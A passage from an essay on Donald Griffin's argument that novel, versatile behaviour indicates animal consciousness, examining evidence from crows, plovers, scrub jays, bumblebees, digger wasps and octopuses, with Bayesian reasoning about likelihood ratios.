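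The symbol helped them identify a common mistake. Scientists who saw that they could never prove pA was 1 had tended to conclude that it must be 0. Griffin had made a similar complaint in 1981 with a graph. He thought that in most of science people's confidence rises with the quality of their evidence, but for consciousness he drew confidence falling as the evidence improved.

Griffin and Speck are also wrong to claim that anyone who believes it is impossible to learn anything about animals' experiences must set pA at 0.5 in every case. Suppose a dog is sniffing a gatepost. It may be consciously smelling only a fox, only a cat, or nothing at all. At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If each were 0.5, they would add up to 1.5.

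Restricting the claim to whether the dog is conscious at all does not save it. If nothing dogs do is evidence either way, it follows only that watching them should not change anyone's mind. Somebody who started with a probability of 0.1, perhaps because she thinks consciousness probably depends on language, would stay at 0.1. Somebody else might reasonably decline to give a figure. Griffin and Speck are right, though, that complete ignorance would not justify setting pA at 0.

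The final value of pA depends partly on its starting value. Suppose, for illustration, that the likelihood ratio for an orangutan's success with a certain problem is 4. For someone who started at 0.5, pA rises to 0.8. For a sceptic who started at 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, so pA rises only to about 0.31. A ratio of 1 would leave both starting values unchanged.

Griffin and Speck hold that the evidence sometimes puts pA well above 0.5. In this example it does so for the person who started at 0.5. The sceptic's estimate has also risen a lot, but the sceptic still thinks the orangutan is probably not conscious.

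The ratio is greater than 1 only if the effectiveness and selection premises are both true. If unconscious thinking handles new problems just as well, or if conscious animals seldom use conscious thinking on them, conscious animals have no advantage and success with new problems is not evidence of consciousness. Griffin and Speck do not estimate the ratio for any experiment. They think the accumulated evidence makes animal consciousness far more likely than not, although none of it is conclusive.

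Evidence can accumulate in this way. A second, independent result with a ratio of 4 would raise the sceptic's odds from 4:9 to 16:9, or a pA of 0.64. But results from two clever animals are not independent if the same doubt applies to both. If unconscious thinking is just as good at solving new problems, the ratio is 1 for the orangutan, for a crow that bends a wire into a hook, and for every other animal on the list. The evidence from brains and communication does not depend on the effectiveness premise like this, so Griffin and Speck had good reason to look for more than one kind of evidence.

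### Slayers, skeptics and proponents

Many of Griffin's critics objected to the whole project and said little about the details of his argument. Marc Bekoff, a biologist, and Colin Allen, a philosopher, collected reviews of his books and other published opinions and divided the writers into three groups. "Slayers" denied that cognitive ethology could succeed. "Skeptics" had many of the same worries but were more open-minded, and "proponents" thought the field had already produced useful work. Bekoff and Allen, who were proponents themselves, admit that the boundaries between the groups are blurred.

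Some of Griffin's critics were fierce. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accused him of "muddled thinking", and Patrick Colgan thought that cognitive ethology had not advanced beyond the anecdotes of a century earlier. Garland Allen argued that inquiries like Griffin's would spread the kind of confusion about human nature that fascism could build on.

George C. Williams, an evolutionary biologist, raised a more serious objection. He argued that biology must deal with what scientists can demonstrate publicly, and that biologists should leave the mental realm out of their explanations because it is entirely private. Bekoff and Allen reply that the privacy of the mental is a contentious philosophical claim, which is odd for an empiricist to rely on. Private experiences may also have effects that scientists can observe, unless Huxley was right that they have none.

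Helena Cronin, reviewing *Animal Minds*, wrote that if cleverness were enough to demonstrate consciousness, scientists could do so "over coffee". As Bekoff and Allen point out, Griffin claimed only that cleverness suggests consciousness. This answers Cronin's objection but leaves open how strongly cleverness suggests consciousness, which readers could reasonably have expected Griffin to explain.

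The skeptics concentrated on method. Sonja Yoerg and Alan Kamil thought that research on animal awareness had revealed impressively complex behaviour but had failed to establish that mental experiences affect what animals do, mainly because the problem is intractable. John Alcock complained that *Animal Minds* offered no practical guidance on testing whether consciousness is a general problem-solving device found throughout the animal kingdom. Bekoff and Allen concede that Griffin made few detailed suggestions for experiments, but credit him with inspiring other people's experiments.

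One of those people was Carolyn Ristau, who had worked with Griffin. She studied piping plovers, which distract predators by behaving as if they were injured. She reported that thinking about what the birds might intend led her to design experiments she would not otherwise have thought of, and these revealed unexpected complexities in the display. These findings would be valuable even if plovers experience nothing. Don Gustafson, in a sympathetic review of *Animal Thinking*, wrote that cognitive ethology could tell people a great deal about what an animal's life is really like, but nothing about "what it is like to have that life".

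### The charge that nobody could test it

Griffin knew that many scientists considered his hypotheses untestable, because people could explain any experimental result with or without consciousness. He gave the example of honeybee dances, which he regarded as evidence that bees communicate intentionally and consciously, but James Gould, who had studied the same dances, concluded that bees are complex automata.

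Griffin replied that scientists often begin with imprecise hypotheses and gradually build a persuasive case. He said Darwin had convinced people in this way that humans are descended from animals. He thought behaviourists held students of animal minds to a standard of proof that other sciences do not apply to new ideas. In the later review, he and Speck called suggestive evidence an "entering wedge" that could lead to better evidence.

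Griffin was right that a science need not start with decisive tests. But even a case built gradually needs observations that are more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. His own research on bats shows how to do this. If the bats had been listening for wingbeats, they should have gone hungry in the noisy room, and if they were using echoes, they should have fed as usual. Griffin did not say how an animal that solves a new problem consciously would behave differently from one that solves it unconsciously, so his argument cannot be tested in the same way.

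Griffin had a better answer to critics who thought they could refute him by explaining behaviour without consciousness. B. F. Skinner had tried to explain even human speech without mentioning conscious thought, yet people know that they are often conscious of what they are saying. Explaining behaviour without consciousness therefore does not show that consciousness is absent. This is a good defence, but it gives no positive reason to believe that an animal is conscious.

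### Later judgements

Griffin's reputation has risen since his death. Gross (2005), in *Donald R. Griffin*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, credited him with rescuing the study of animal consciousness from "limbo". Ristau (2022), in *Revisiting Donald Griffin, founder of cognitive ethology*, recalls that he faced great hostility and some acceptance. At first he avoided campaigning for animal welfare because he feared that doing so would make it even harder to persuade scientists that animals are sentient. In a summary of her three-volume biography of Griffin, published in 2024, Ristau lists versatility in meeting novel challenges alongside neural evidence and communication, without ranking them.

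The scientists and philosophers who commented on the biography disagree about how much Griffin achieved. Gutfreund, a neurobiologist, thinks that Griffin's attempt to found a science of animal consciousness fell short of its revolutionary goals but led to significant progress in understanding animal cognition. This seems a fair description of Ristau's work on plovers. Andrews (2024) argues in *Griffin's slow burn revolution in philosophy and comparative cognition* that the revolution is not yet complete and that Griffin's influence on philosophy has been immense. Jones, a biologist, sees a pattern across Griffin's career, in which some of his ideas were first ridiculed, then opposed, and finally seemed self-evident. This certainly happened with echolocation.

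Animal consciousness has not become self-evident in the same way, but Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, observes that scientists now find it less controversial to say that all vertebrates and many invertebrates have conscious experiences. Scientists can accept that conclusion without accepting Griffin's argument from versatility, since they may find other evidence more convincing. Some still reject the conclusion, or doubt that it belongs in science. The 2026 volume of *Comparative Cognition & Behavior Reviews* includes a set of articles on Griffin's question, with a group by "Consciousness Skeptics" that includes "Endorsing Nonhuman Consciousness Is Defensible Ethics but Dubious Science".

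## Was the challenge really new to the animal?

Griffin and Speck argued that a reaction to a situation could hardly be preprogrammed if neither the animal nor its ancestors had met that situation before. Darwin's worms suggest otherwise, because an inborn habit may happen to fit an unfamiliar leaf.

A problem that looks new to an observer can be old, or at least less new than it looks, in three ways:

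- An evolved routine fits it, as may have happened with the worms.
- Past experience generalises to it. A dog that has learned to push open the kitchen door may push open a garden gate it has never seen.
- Trial and error solves it on the spot. The animal has no idea of the solution at first, but it tries one thing after another and repeats whatever seems to help. By the time it succeeds, the last few minutes have taught it what to do.

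Every success depends partly on history, because an animal with nothing to draw on could respond appropriately only by luck. Instead of asking whether a challenge was entirely new, it is therefore more useful to ask which part of the response was new, and whether the old parts would have been enough to produce it.

### Betty's hooks

Betty, a New Caledonian crow in an Oxford laboratory, especially impressed Griffin and Speck. Wild crows of her species make hooked tools from twigs and leaves and use them to drag insects and other prey out of crevices. In the laboratory, a small bucket of meat stood at the bottom of a vertical tube, and Betty and a male crow had to choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift it out. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

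Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik reported this in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* in 2002, along with new trials in which they gave the birds only a straight, nine-centimetre piece of garden wire. They counted a trial as valid if one of the birds got the food, and as invalid if a bird dropped the wire into the tube and could not get it back. In nine of the ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and lifted the bucket. In the other, the male got the food with a straight wire. There were also seven invalid trials, which Griffin and Speck leave out when they say that Betty made hooks in nine trials out of ten.

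In all but one case Betty tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average. Then she wedged one end into sticky tape near the tube, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. Weir and colleagues had good reasons to think bending wire was new to her. She was not familiar with wire, and the only bendable things she had handled in the laboratory were pipe-cleaners, for an hour, a year earlier. She had used hooks that the experimenters supplied, but she had never seen anyone bend one.

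Betty had already made a hook and got the meat before the new trials began, so her nine successes in them show that she could do it reliably, not that she could meet a new challenge. Only the first hook could have been an invention, and it may not have been, because nobody knew what she had done before researchers caught her in the wild as a juvenile in March 2000.

Griffin and Speck argued that Betty's behaviour was innovative because crows do not find wire in nature and bending it is very different from cutting twigs or leaves. As far as anyone knew in 2003, wild crows made their hooks by cutting. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) showed that wild crows also bend their tools. In field aviaries, 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts of some or all of theirs. All ten held the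 stem underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill. One also pushed its tools against hard surfaces, and another wedged them upright in holes and pulled them sideways, much as Betty had done with the tape.

The stems are springier than garden wire, so a crow must flex them well beyond the shape it wants. Pulling a wire just as hard leaves a pronounced bend. Betty may simply have handled the wire as she would a stem, applying a familiar action to a new material.

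The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much this weakens the inference that Betty invented the technique, leaving aside for now whether she was conscious. Suppose, generously, that a crow capable of inventing it would always bend the wire. If a crow merely following its species' routine would bend the wire only 5 times in 100, the ratio is 20, and Betty's hook is strong evidence of invention. But if such a crow would bend it as often as the wild-caught crows bent stems, 10 times in 18, the ratio is only 1.8.

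Bending a wire differs from bending a plant stem, and not every bend makes a hook that will hold a bucket. Nobody knows how often a New Caledonian crow would bend a wire that did not need bending because, as Rutz and colleagues point out, the original experiment lacked that control. If Betty, the crow in that experiment, had also bent wires when a straight one would do, she was probably following a routine. Bending them only when she needed a hook would be much better evidence of invention.

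Some evidence in Betty's favour remains. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) describes later experiments in which she had to bend or unbend strips of aluminium to reach food. She quickly found new ways of bending them, and when a strip needed straightening, she modified it appropriately in four of five trials. A routine for making tools more curved would not explain the straightening. But there were only five such trials, all with one bird who had already had plenty of practice at reshaping metal, and wild crows also adjust the shafts of their tools while foraging.

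Rutz and colleagues claim only that Betty's performance might not require anything exceptional, not that she lacked understanding. They now regard rooks as the most compelling case of spontaneous hook-making. Captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks, and nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food, so an inherited habit of bending tools is a much less likely explanation. Researchers still need to check whether rooks bend twigs when building nests.

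Betty may still have been conscious of what she was doing, since people are often conscious while they do familiar things. But her case is now much weaker support for an argument based on novelty.

### The plover and the intruder

Ristau's experiments on piping plovers show that an evolved routine can be flexible. These birds nest on open beaches. In the injury display, a parent moves away from the nest dragging its wings, and flies off once the predator has followed it for some distance. Ristau used people as intruders and found that the plovers generally displayed in a direction that would lead a follower away from the eggs or chicks. They also watched the intruders, and often came closer or displayed more vigorously when not followed.

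The plovers also showed more alarm at people who had earlier come close to the nest than at people who had only walked past at a distance. In another experiment, they stayed off the nest longer when a passer-by looked towards it than when he looked out to sea.

This behaviour is clearly flexible, since a plover that flapped about in the same way whenever it saw a large animal would do none of it. But although the particular people were new to the plovers, the type of threat is ancient. Predators have presumably been eating plovers' eggs for as long as there have been plovers, and natural selection could have favoured birds that noticed where a predator was looking or remembered which one had come too close.

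Ristau asked whether the birds intended to lead intruders away. Her results bear on that question even if the threat was not new, but they provide little support for the novelty premise. Griffin often wrote as if versatile behaviour and responses to novel challenges were the same thing, whereas the plovers show versatile behaviour in response to a very old problem.

### What scrub jays know about their caches

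Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. Griffin and Speck used them as another example of versatility, because the birds seem to remember what they hid, where and how long ago. In people, such details are part of episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past, which normally includes the feeling of having been there. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, who did the first experiments, called the jays' memory "episodic-like" because they could not test for that feeling.

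The researchers had raised their jays by hand. *Time in mind* explains that this let them control whether a bird ever learned that worms go bad. Jays in one group learned during training that wax worms, their favourite food, were fresh four hours after being hidden but rotten after 124 hours. Peanuts were edible after either interval. On the test trials, a jay hid one food in one half of a sand-filled ice-cube tray, and 120 hours later it hid the other food in the other half. Four hours after that, it could search both halves.

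Before the search, Clayton and Dickinson removed all the food and replaced the sand, so that the jays could not find anything by sight or smell. 80 per cent of the birds looked first on the worm side when the worms would have been four hours old, but all of them looked first on the peanut side when the worms would have been 124 hours old. A second group of jays had always found fresh worms, because the experimenters had secretly replaced the old ones. These birds went to the worm side first after both delays, so the first group did not switch simply because they forgot worms faster than peanuts.

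Griffin and Speck get the delays wrong. They say that the jays went for the worms four days after hiding them and for the peanuts after five days. The longer delay was just over five days, but the shorter one was four hours. The mistake makes the jays' sense of time seem much finer than the experiment showed, since telling four days from five is much harder than telling four hours from five days.

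Critics have proposed simpler explanations of the jays' choices. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that ordinary associative learning can account for "what" and "where", as when a rat learns to press one lever for water and another for food. The evidence for episodic memory therefore depends mostly on "when". A jay might judge "when" by how familiar each side of the tray seemed, without recalling how much time had passed. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports that later experiments ruled out this explanation.

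Another possibility is that the jays' memory of exactly where they put their favourite food fades over five days. A jay that no longer knew where its worms were might look somewhere else, and with only two places to search, that would be the peanut side. Worsfold and colleagues therefore gave their birds four trays to search, two of which had never contained food. If the memory had merely faded, the searches should spread across all the trays. But only four of the 11 jays completed both tests, too few for one of the main statistical comparisons to reach the usual threshold for significance, whatever the birds did.

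There is better evidence against the fading-memory explanation. *Why might animals remember?* reports that jays can learn to look for worms after a long interval but not after a short one. A fading memory would produce the opposite pattern. Jays also change their expectations about food they have already hidden if they find that other food of the same kind has rotted at an unexpected rate.

The jays' memory is impressive, but the task was hardly a new challenge. Scrub jays hid perishable food long before anyone tested them on it, and each of these birds had at least four pairs of practice trials, then another pair of training trials, before its test. Only the particular combination of tray, food and date was new each time. The jays generalised from past experience to a new case by applying what they had learned about worms in general to their memory of one occasion.

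The experiments also cannot show whether a jay has any experience of remembering, as Worsfold and colleagues accept. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (Pennartz, Farisco and Evers, 2019) counts episodic memory among six indicators of consciousness, but defines it as conscious recall of what happened, where and when. The jays have shown that they can use these three kinds of information, but calling this episodic memory in the full sense already assumes that the recall was conscious.

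### Thieves and their own caches

Jays also steal from each other. Nathan Emery and Clayton let jays hide worms either in private or with another jay watching from the next cage, then let them recover the worms alone a few hours later. Jays that had been watched moved more of their worms to new places, but only if they had themselves stolen food from other jays. Those that had seen others hide food but had never stolen any did not.

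On one interpretation, the thieves used their own experience of stealing to anticipate what the observer might do. This challenge is more plausibly new than the choice between worms and peanuts, since a jay that had only ever been the thief would have to apply what it knew to a situation in which it might be the victim. But jays have long faced the threat of theft. The birds might also have learned simple rules from earlier encounters, such as keeping food away from other jays.

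van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, offered an explanation that did not need a separate rule for each result. They built a computer model of a jay in which stress makes the bird hide more food. A model jay under observation is stressed, so it moves its worms about while the other bird is still there. Later it remembers hiding food in places that are now empty. Its failed searches cause more stress, and so it hides its worms again.

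Van der Vaart and colleagues simulated jays that behaved much as Emery and Clayton's seven real ones had, even though the simulated birds had no memory of an observer and no representation of what other jays might know. Van der Vaart's team suggests that a real thief might be more stressed because it has learned that trays can move between cages. A jay without this experience might see no danger in a neighbour that cannot reach its food.

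This shows that the observed pattern does not require a jay to think about another jay's intentions, but not that real jays work like the model. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* describes a test of whether jays hide more food after food has been stolen from their caches, as the model assumes, and rejects the stress explanation. Learned rules remain a possible explanation, although van der Vaart and colleagues themselves complain that critics tend to invent a new rule for every new result.

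### Bumblebees and string

Pulling a string to get food comes closer to being a truly new problem for bumblebees, which do not forage this way in nature. In 2016 Sylvain Alem, Lars Chittka and their colleagues published experiments in which they put artificial flowers containing sugar water under a small transparent table. A bee could see a flower but could get the drink only by pulling the attached string until the flower slid out.

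Very few untrained bees solved the problem. Most could learn to solve it when the experimenters trained them in stages, starting with flowers that were easy to reach and gradually moving the flowers further under the table. Some also learned after watching a trained bee from a distance.

Associative learning explains much of the bees' success at pulling strings. A bee that has drunk from these flowers tries to reach one under the table and happens to move the string, which brings the flower a little closer. It repeats the movement until it can drink. A bee that has watched another one may first learn only that the string is a good place to land, and then discover the pulling for itself.

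Alem and his colleagues tested this explanation by coiling the string so the first tugs did not bring the flower closer, and untrained bees failed. They seem to have needed to see the flower move after each pull, which suggests they had not worked out beforehand what pulling would do.

Dahi's opaque tube removed the same kind of feedback, so his first success is harder to explain by trial and error than the bees' success. But he had already made many failed attempts and may have been trying anything he could think of.

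The few untrained bees that did succeed show why it is risky to generalise from one exceptional animal. If enough animals try enough things, a few will do something appropriate by chance. A film of one of those bees, without its many unsuccessful companions, could look as remarkable as the film of Betty. Dahi was not one of a large group, but one success in two animals is weak evidence of how often orangutans would have the same idea.

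### What would count as a fair test

To show that an animal has solved a new problem, an experimenter needs to know how it grew up. Clayton and Dickinson knew what their jays had learned about rotten worms because they had controlled it, but nobody knew what Betty the crow had done with plant stems before her capture. Hand-rearing is not enough, because animals may still have inherited a tendency to do what the test requires. Rutz and colleagues admit that nobody can record everything a species does in the wild before bringing it into the laboratory. Experimenters can still look for a relevant tendency, for instance by giving crows wire when they don't need a hook, to see whether they bend it anyway.

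The first trial, including everything the animal tried before it succeeded, matters most. After that, even an excellent record may show only that the animal remembers what worked. But each animal has only one first success, and it might be luck. Researchers can address this by testing many animals and reporting the failures, as Alem and his colleagues did.

Altered versions of the task can then show what the animal has grasped. Darwin's glued pine needles were an early attempt at this. The best alterations make the old action fail, such as giving Betty a strip that needed straightening or teaching jays that food improves with age.

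Finally, the experimenter should state a rival mechanism and what it predicts before running the test. Simple learning can produce surprising behaviour, so it is not enough to say that a behaviour looks too clever for it. The stress model of the jays is useful even if it is wrong, because its predictions can be checked against real birds. It predicts that jays will start moving their food only after several failed searches, and that stress from any cause will have the same effect as being watched by another jay.

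It is difficult to establish whether a challenge was really new to an animal. Animals whose past experience is well documented usually live in captivity, while Griffin wanted to study animals in natural settings. Testing whether an animal can apply what it has learned to an altered task takes repeated trials, but each trial makes the problem more familiar. An animal may also fail the altered task because it is bored, frightened or not hungry.

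Suppose that experimenters have raised a rook by hand and recorded its experience, and that its species has no tendency to bend things. The rook still makes a hook at the first attempt, leaves the wire alone when a straight one will do, and straightens a wire that is too curved. We could reasonably conclude that it had represented the problem in some way and chosen an action to suit it. That would be flexible cognition, and probably access consciousness as well.

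The experiments would have ruled out a fixed routine, a generalised habit and a lucky series of tries, but a rook could still compare possible actions and pick the right one without experiencing anything. This possibility is worth taking seriously because people process so much information unconsciously. Griffin needs the effectiveness premise to argue against it, however new the problem was.

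## Why complex behaviour is a poor guide to awareness

Some of the behaviour that most tempts people to credit animals with conscious thought is not a response to anything new. Male bowerbirds clear a patch of ground, build an elaborate structure of twigs and grass on it, and display there to attract females. They decorate these bowers with fruit, flowers and occasionally coins, jewellery or car keys, and they throw the flowers out when they fade. Bowerbirds presumably built bowers long before they had human objects to decorate them with, so the building gives little support to the novelty premise. But it is so intricate that an observer might well feel that the bird must know what it is doing.

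Intricate behaviour would be a good guide to awareness if conscious animals were much more likely than others to show it. But quite simple mechanisms can also produce it.

### Simple rules with elaborate results

Termite mounds, a standard example, contain chambers and passages, but nobody supposes that a termite has a mental plan of the whole mound. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that each worker responds to what other workers have built. A lump of soil makes the next termite more likely to drop its soil there, so lumps grow into pillars without any termite directing the work.

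Social behaviour can mislead observers in the same way. Suppose two chimpanzees are fighting and a third attacks one of them, so that the other wins. Later, the winner helps the third chimpanzee in another fight. It looks as though the winner remembered a favour and returned it. Charlotte Hemelrijk, who later helped to build the stress model of the jays, produced a similar pattern in a computer simulation whose agents remember no favours. Marian Stamp Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist who studies animal welfare, describes this work in *Who Needs Consciousness?* (2001).

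Hemelrijk's agents wander and fight whoever they meet. Each has a number that represents its capacity to win, which goes up with each win. A winner then turns more sharply, which keeps it near the fight, while a loser straightens its path and tends to leave. After a while the strong agents are together in the middle, with the weak ones around the edge. The strong agents keep attacking their neighbours and sometimes happen to attack one that is already fighting, which helps its opponent. Since the same few agents are always close together, they often end up "helping" an agent that has "helped" them.

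Real chimpanzees may still remember favours. Researchers could test this by checking whether chimpanzees help former allies more often than they help others who are equally close. Until someone does, a returned favour is weak evidence of memory and even weaker evidence of conscious calculation.

Some elaborate actions don't require a head. A male fruit fly courts by vibrating a wing to produce a song. In 2008, J. Dylan Clyne and Gero Miesenböck reported that headless flies also sang when the experimenters used light to activate certain nerve cells in their bodies. This is only part of courtship, since a headless fly does not find a female or decide to court her. But a listener could not tell from the song alone whether the fly had a brain.

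### The digger wasp

For decades, writers on minds and machines have used a digger wasp to show how mindless an impressive routine can be. The usual version comes from *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. A female wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. Wooldridge wrote that somebody once repeated this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

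The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour and contrasted it with human consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years and asked whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the story back to find out what the wasps had actually done.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. He tricked one wasp forty times, and the others he tested in her colony were just as stubborn. In a second colony some distance away, a wasp took the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it straight into the burrow, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in another place, he found stubborn wasps again. Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were normal and the others exceptional. He did not explain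 why, but the conclusion suited his view that instinct governs insects and that they cannot reason.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test around 1900 with a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On the days they describe, the wasp went back inside four to seven times before dragging the grasshopper straight in. Wooldridge's source was probably a popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which reports Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge kept the forty repetitions but left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name, so his readers could not easily check the story.

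Later studies also had mixed results. The most systematic was by Jane Brockmann, who in 1985 reported tests on 31 wasps. Each time a wasp was in her burrow, Brockmann moved the prey to a different one of 15 places around the entrance. Twelve wasps went back inside all 15 times. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repeated visits may serve a purpose. Brockmann thought they were an adaptation to the risk of prey getting stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner, who published tests on several species in 1959, found that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Such a wasp would have to learn a new way of turning before she could skip the visit.

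Keijzer concludes that the story gives a misleadingly one-sided picture of wasps. He is right, but the better evidence does not show that wasps are aware of what they are doing. A wasp might stop going back because the urge to inspect the burrow weakens each time she acts on it, which would not require any thought. Going back forty times does not show that a wasp has no experiences either, since she may still see the cricket each time.

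The test is also a strange way to judge a wasp, because it covers so little of her life. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species that looks after more than one nest at a time. A female visits a nest without bringing food, then brings a number of caterpillars that depends on what she found there. The Baerendses showed this by changing the number of caterpillars in plaster nests. One visit could influence a wasp's deliveries for the rest of that day and even the next. Their experiments are much better evidence of the wasp's memory than the cricket test is of her stupidity, but they are far less famous.

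### Counting the steps

The complexity of the wasp's behaviour has no obvious measure. Wells, Huxley and Wells described four steps: she drags the cricket to the threshold, goes in, comes out and pulls it in. Baerends described much the same sequence in another species in about twice as many steps: the wasp puts the caterpillar beside the burrow, digs, goes in head first, backs out, turns round, positions her abdomen over the hole, grabs the caterpillar and drags it in backwards. He could also have described what each leg was doing. None of these descriptions is wrong, so the number of steps depends partly on the observer.

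Comparing species is even harder, because no common unit exists for deciding whether a bower is more complex than a honeybee's dance. One could measure the rules an animal follows instead of the results, but an observer usually sees only the results, and these can look complicated even when the rules are very simple, as in the society of Hemelrijk's agents.

Some of the complexity in an animal's behaviour may come from its surroundings. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, imagined an ant walking across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant may only be heading for home and turning aside whenever something blocks its way. The path is complicated mostly because the beach is, and on a smooth floor the same ant might walk in a nearly straight line.

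One of Teschner's wasps had dug her burrow on a steep sandy slope, where caterpillars tend to slide away. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the hole, turned round, and failed to grab it quickly enough. The seventh time, she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

A record of all her movements would be long and complicated, but largely because of the slope, so its complexity would be a poor basis for judging her. The best evidence in the record that she was adjusting to the problem is her new grip, which would take up only a line or two.

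### Pain without cleverness

An animal may do something elaborate without being aware of it, and it may also have a vivid experience while doing very little, as someone lying awake with toothache does. Dawkins points out that nobody needs to be very clever to feel pain, hunger or fear. When she tells people that she works on chickens, they often reply that chickens are not very clever, as if this justified taking less care of them. She wonders whether they mean that chickens feel less pain, or that their pain matters less.

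Dawkins raises the possibility that pain, fear and pleasure are far older than the ability to solve problems by thinking. If so, searching for consciousness only among the best problem-solvers would miss many of the animals that can suffer.

Clever behaviour is not evidence of pain. Octopuses behave in such sophisticated ways that some researchers consider them the invertebrates most likely to be conscious. In *Designing Brains for Pain*, Key and Brown (2018) doubt that the behaviour shows octopuses are conscious. For example, a severed octopus arm will accept a piece of sardine but reject one soaked in quinine, an unpleasant chemical. The arm can therefore produce what looks like disgust without the rest of the octopus.

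Key and Brown also discuss experiments in which blinded octopuses learned to tell two objects apart by touch. The octopuses got food for accepting one object and a mild electric shock for accepting the other. After researchers removed one part of the brain, the octopuses no longer rejected the wrong object, but the shock still made them swim away, dragging the object with them. Key and Brown argue that if pain made them flee, it was not enough to make them let go, so learning to avoid an object is not evidence of pain.

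The experiments are good evidence that fleeing and learning to reject an object depend on different parts of the brain. They do not show that an undamaged octopus feels nothing when it gets a shock, just as the man with the broken back in Romanes's example could presumably still feel a pinch on the arm. Key and Brown conclude that octopuses cannot feel pain, but they base this on a theory about the brain circuits that pain requires. Someone who doubts the theory can accept their criticism of the behavioural evidence and remain undecided about whether octopuses feel pain.

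Griffin did not think that only clever animals suffer. In 1981, he wrote that most scientists could easily accept that injured animals feel a sort of pain, but he left the detailed study of animals' feelings out of his book. His argument from versatility is also about thinking, so it can't be used to judge how much a chicken minds its cage.

### Griffin on instinct

Griffin and Speck (2004), in *New evidence of animal consciousness*, restricted the versatility argument to novel challenges, which should exclude bower building and most of what digger wasps do. But Griffin never thought that instinctive behaviour must be unconscious, and his earlier work discussed some of it as a possible case of conscious thinking.

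One example was the injury display of plovers and some other birds. In 1949 a reviewer named Armstrong recommended the term "injury-simulation" because "injury-feigning" sounded more like deliberate deceit. He thought the display had evolved from movements that first served other purposes, such as threatening rivals. Griffin replied that even if this was true, the bird might still use the display consciously. He took a similar view of bowerbirds. A. J. Marshall, who had studied them, thought they might enjoy their displays but probably chose their decorations compulsively, because of their heredity and physiology. Griffin complained that biologists had not asked whether the birds have any idea what their building will achieve.

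Griffin was right that an inherited behaviour can be conscious. People do not have to learn to cry when they are hurt, and they feel the pain. He also admitted that there was no adequate evidence either way about the birds.

Griffin remained curious about animals that are famous for their instincts. Gould (2004) recalls Griffin asking him whether he thought honeybees know what they are doing. Gould answered, "I hope not." According to Kirkus Reviews, Griffin wondered in *Animal Thinking* (1984) whether a beaver has the pond in mind as it drags mud and branches through the water, and in *Animal Minds* (1992) he gave many examples to suggest that a lot goes on even in the "minds" of bees and ants.

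This open-mindedness becomes a problem when Griffin wants to use behaviour as evidence of consciousness. If flexible and fixed displays both suggest that a bird is thinking consciously, observing the display doesn't help us decide whether it is. Griffin could fairly reply that he never called fixed behaviour evidence for consciousness, and only refused to treat it as evidence against, since an animal may be conscious without showing a particular marker.

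If flexible behaviour raises the probability that an animal is thinking consciously, its absence must lower it. Suppose that discovering a bird's display is completely fixed did not change the probability that the bird is thinking consciously. Then birds that think consciously and birds that do not would be equally likely to have fixed displays. They would also be equally likely to have flexible ones, so a flexible display would not be evidence of conscious thinking either.

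The two effects balance. In the earlier example, success raised an estimate of 50 per cent to 75 and failure lowered it to about 33. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should expect success 40 per cent of the time and failure 60 per cent. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is 50 per cent, which is where she started.

Griffin's reply is still nearly right when few conscious animals have the marker. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 conscious animals would invent a certain tool, but only 1 in 1,000 animals that are not conscious. The likelihood ratio for inventing it is 20, so a single invention would be strong evidence of consciousness. The ratio for not inventing it is 980 ÷ 999, or about 0.98, which would lower an estimate of 50 per cent only to about 49.5 per cent. It would therefore be unfair to conclude much from a failure like that of Ron, the orangutan who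 failed with the opaque tube, or from the absence of the marker in a species that nobody has tested properly.

But small effects add up. If 100 members of a species each had a fair and independent chance to invent the tool, and all failed, the estimated probability that the species is conscious would fall from 50 per cent to about 13. Griffin could avoid this by saying that conscious animals of that species were no more likely than unconscious ones to invent the tool, but then he could not have counted success as evidence of consciousness.

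Griffin could have allowed for negative results without claiming that any animal feels nothing, because his symbol pA refers to a particular experience. If a plover displayed the same way whether or not anyone followed it, this would lower the probability that it was thinking about leading the intruder away, but would hardly affect the probability that it was frightened. Ristau's plovers did adjust their displays, which is some evidence, though not very strong, that they were thinking about leading the intruder away.

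### What Dawkins thinks is missing

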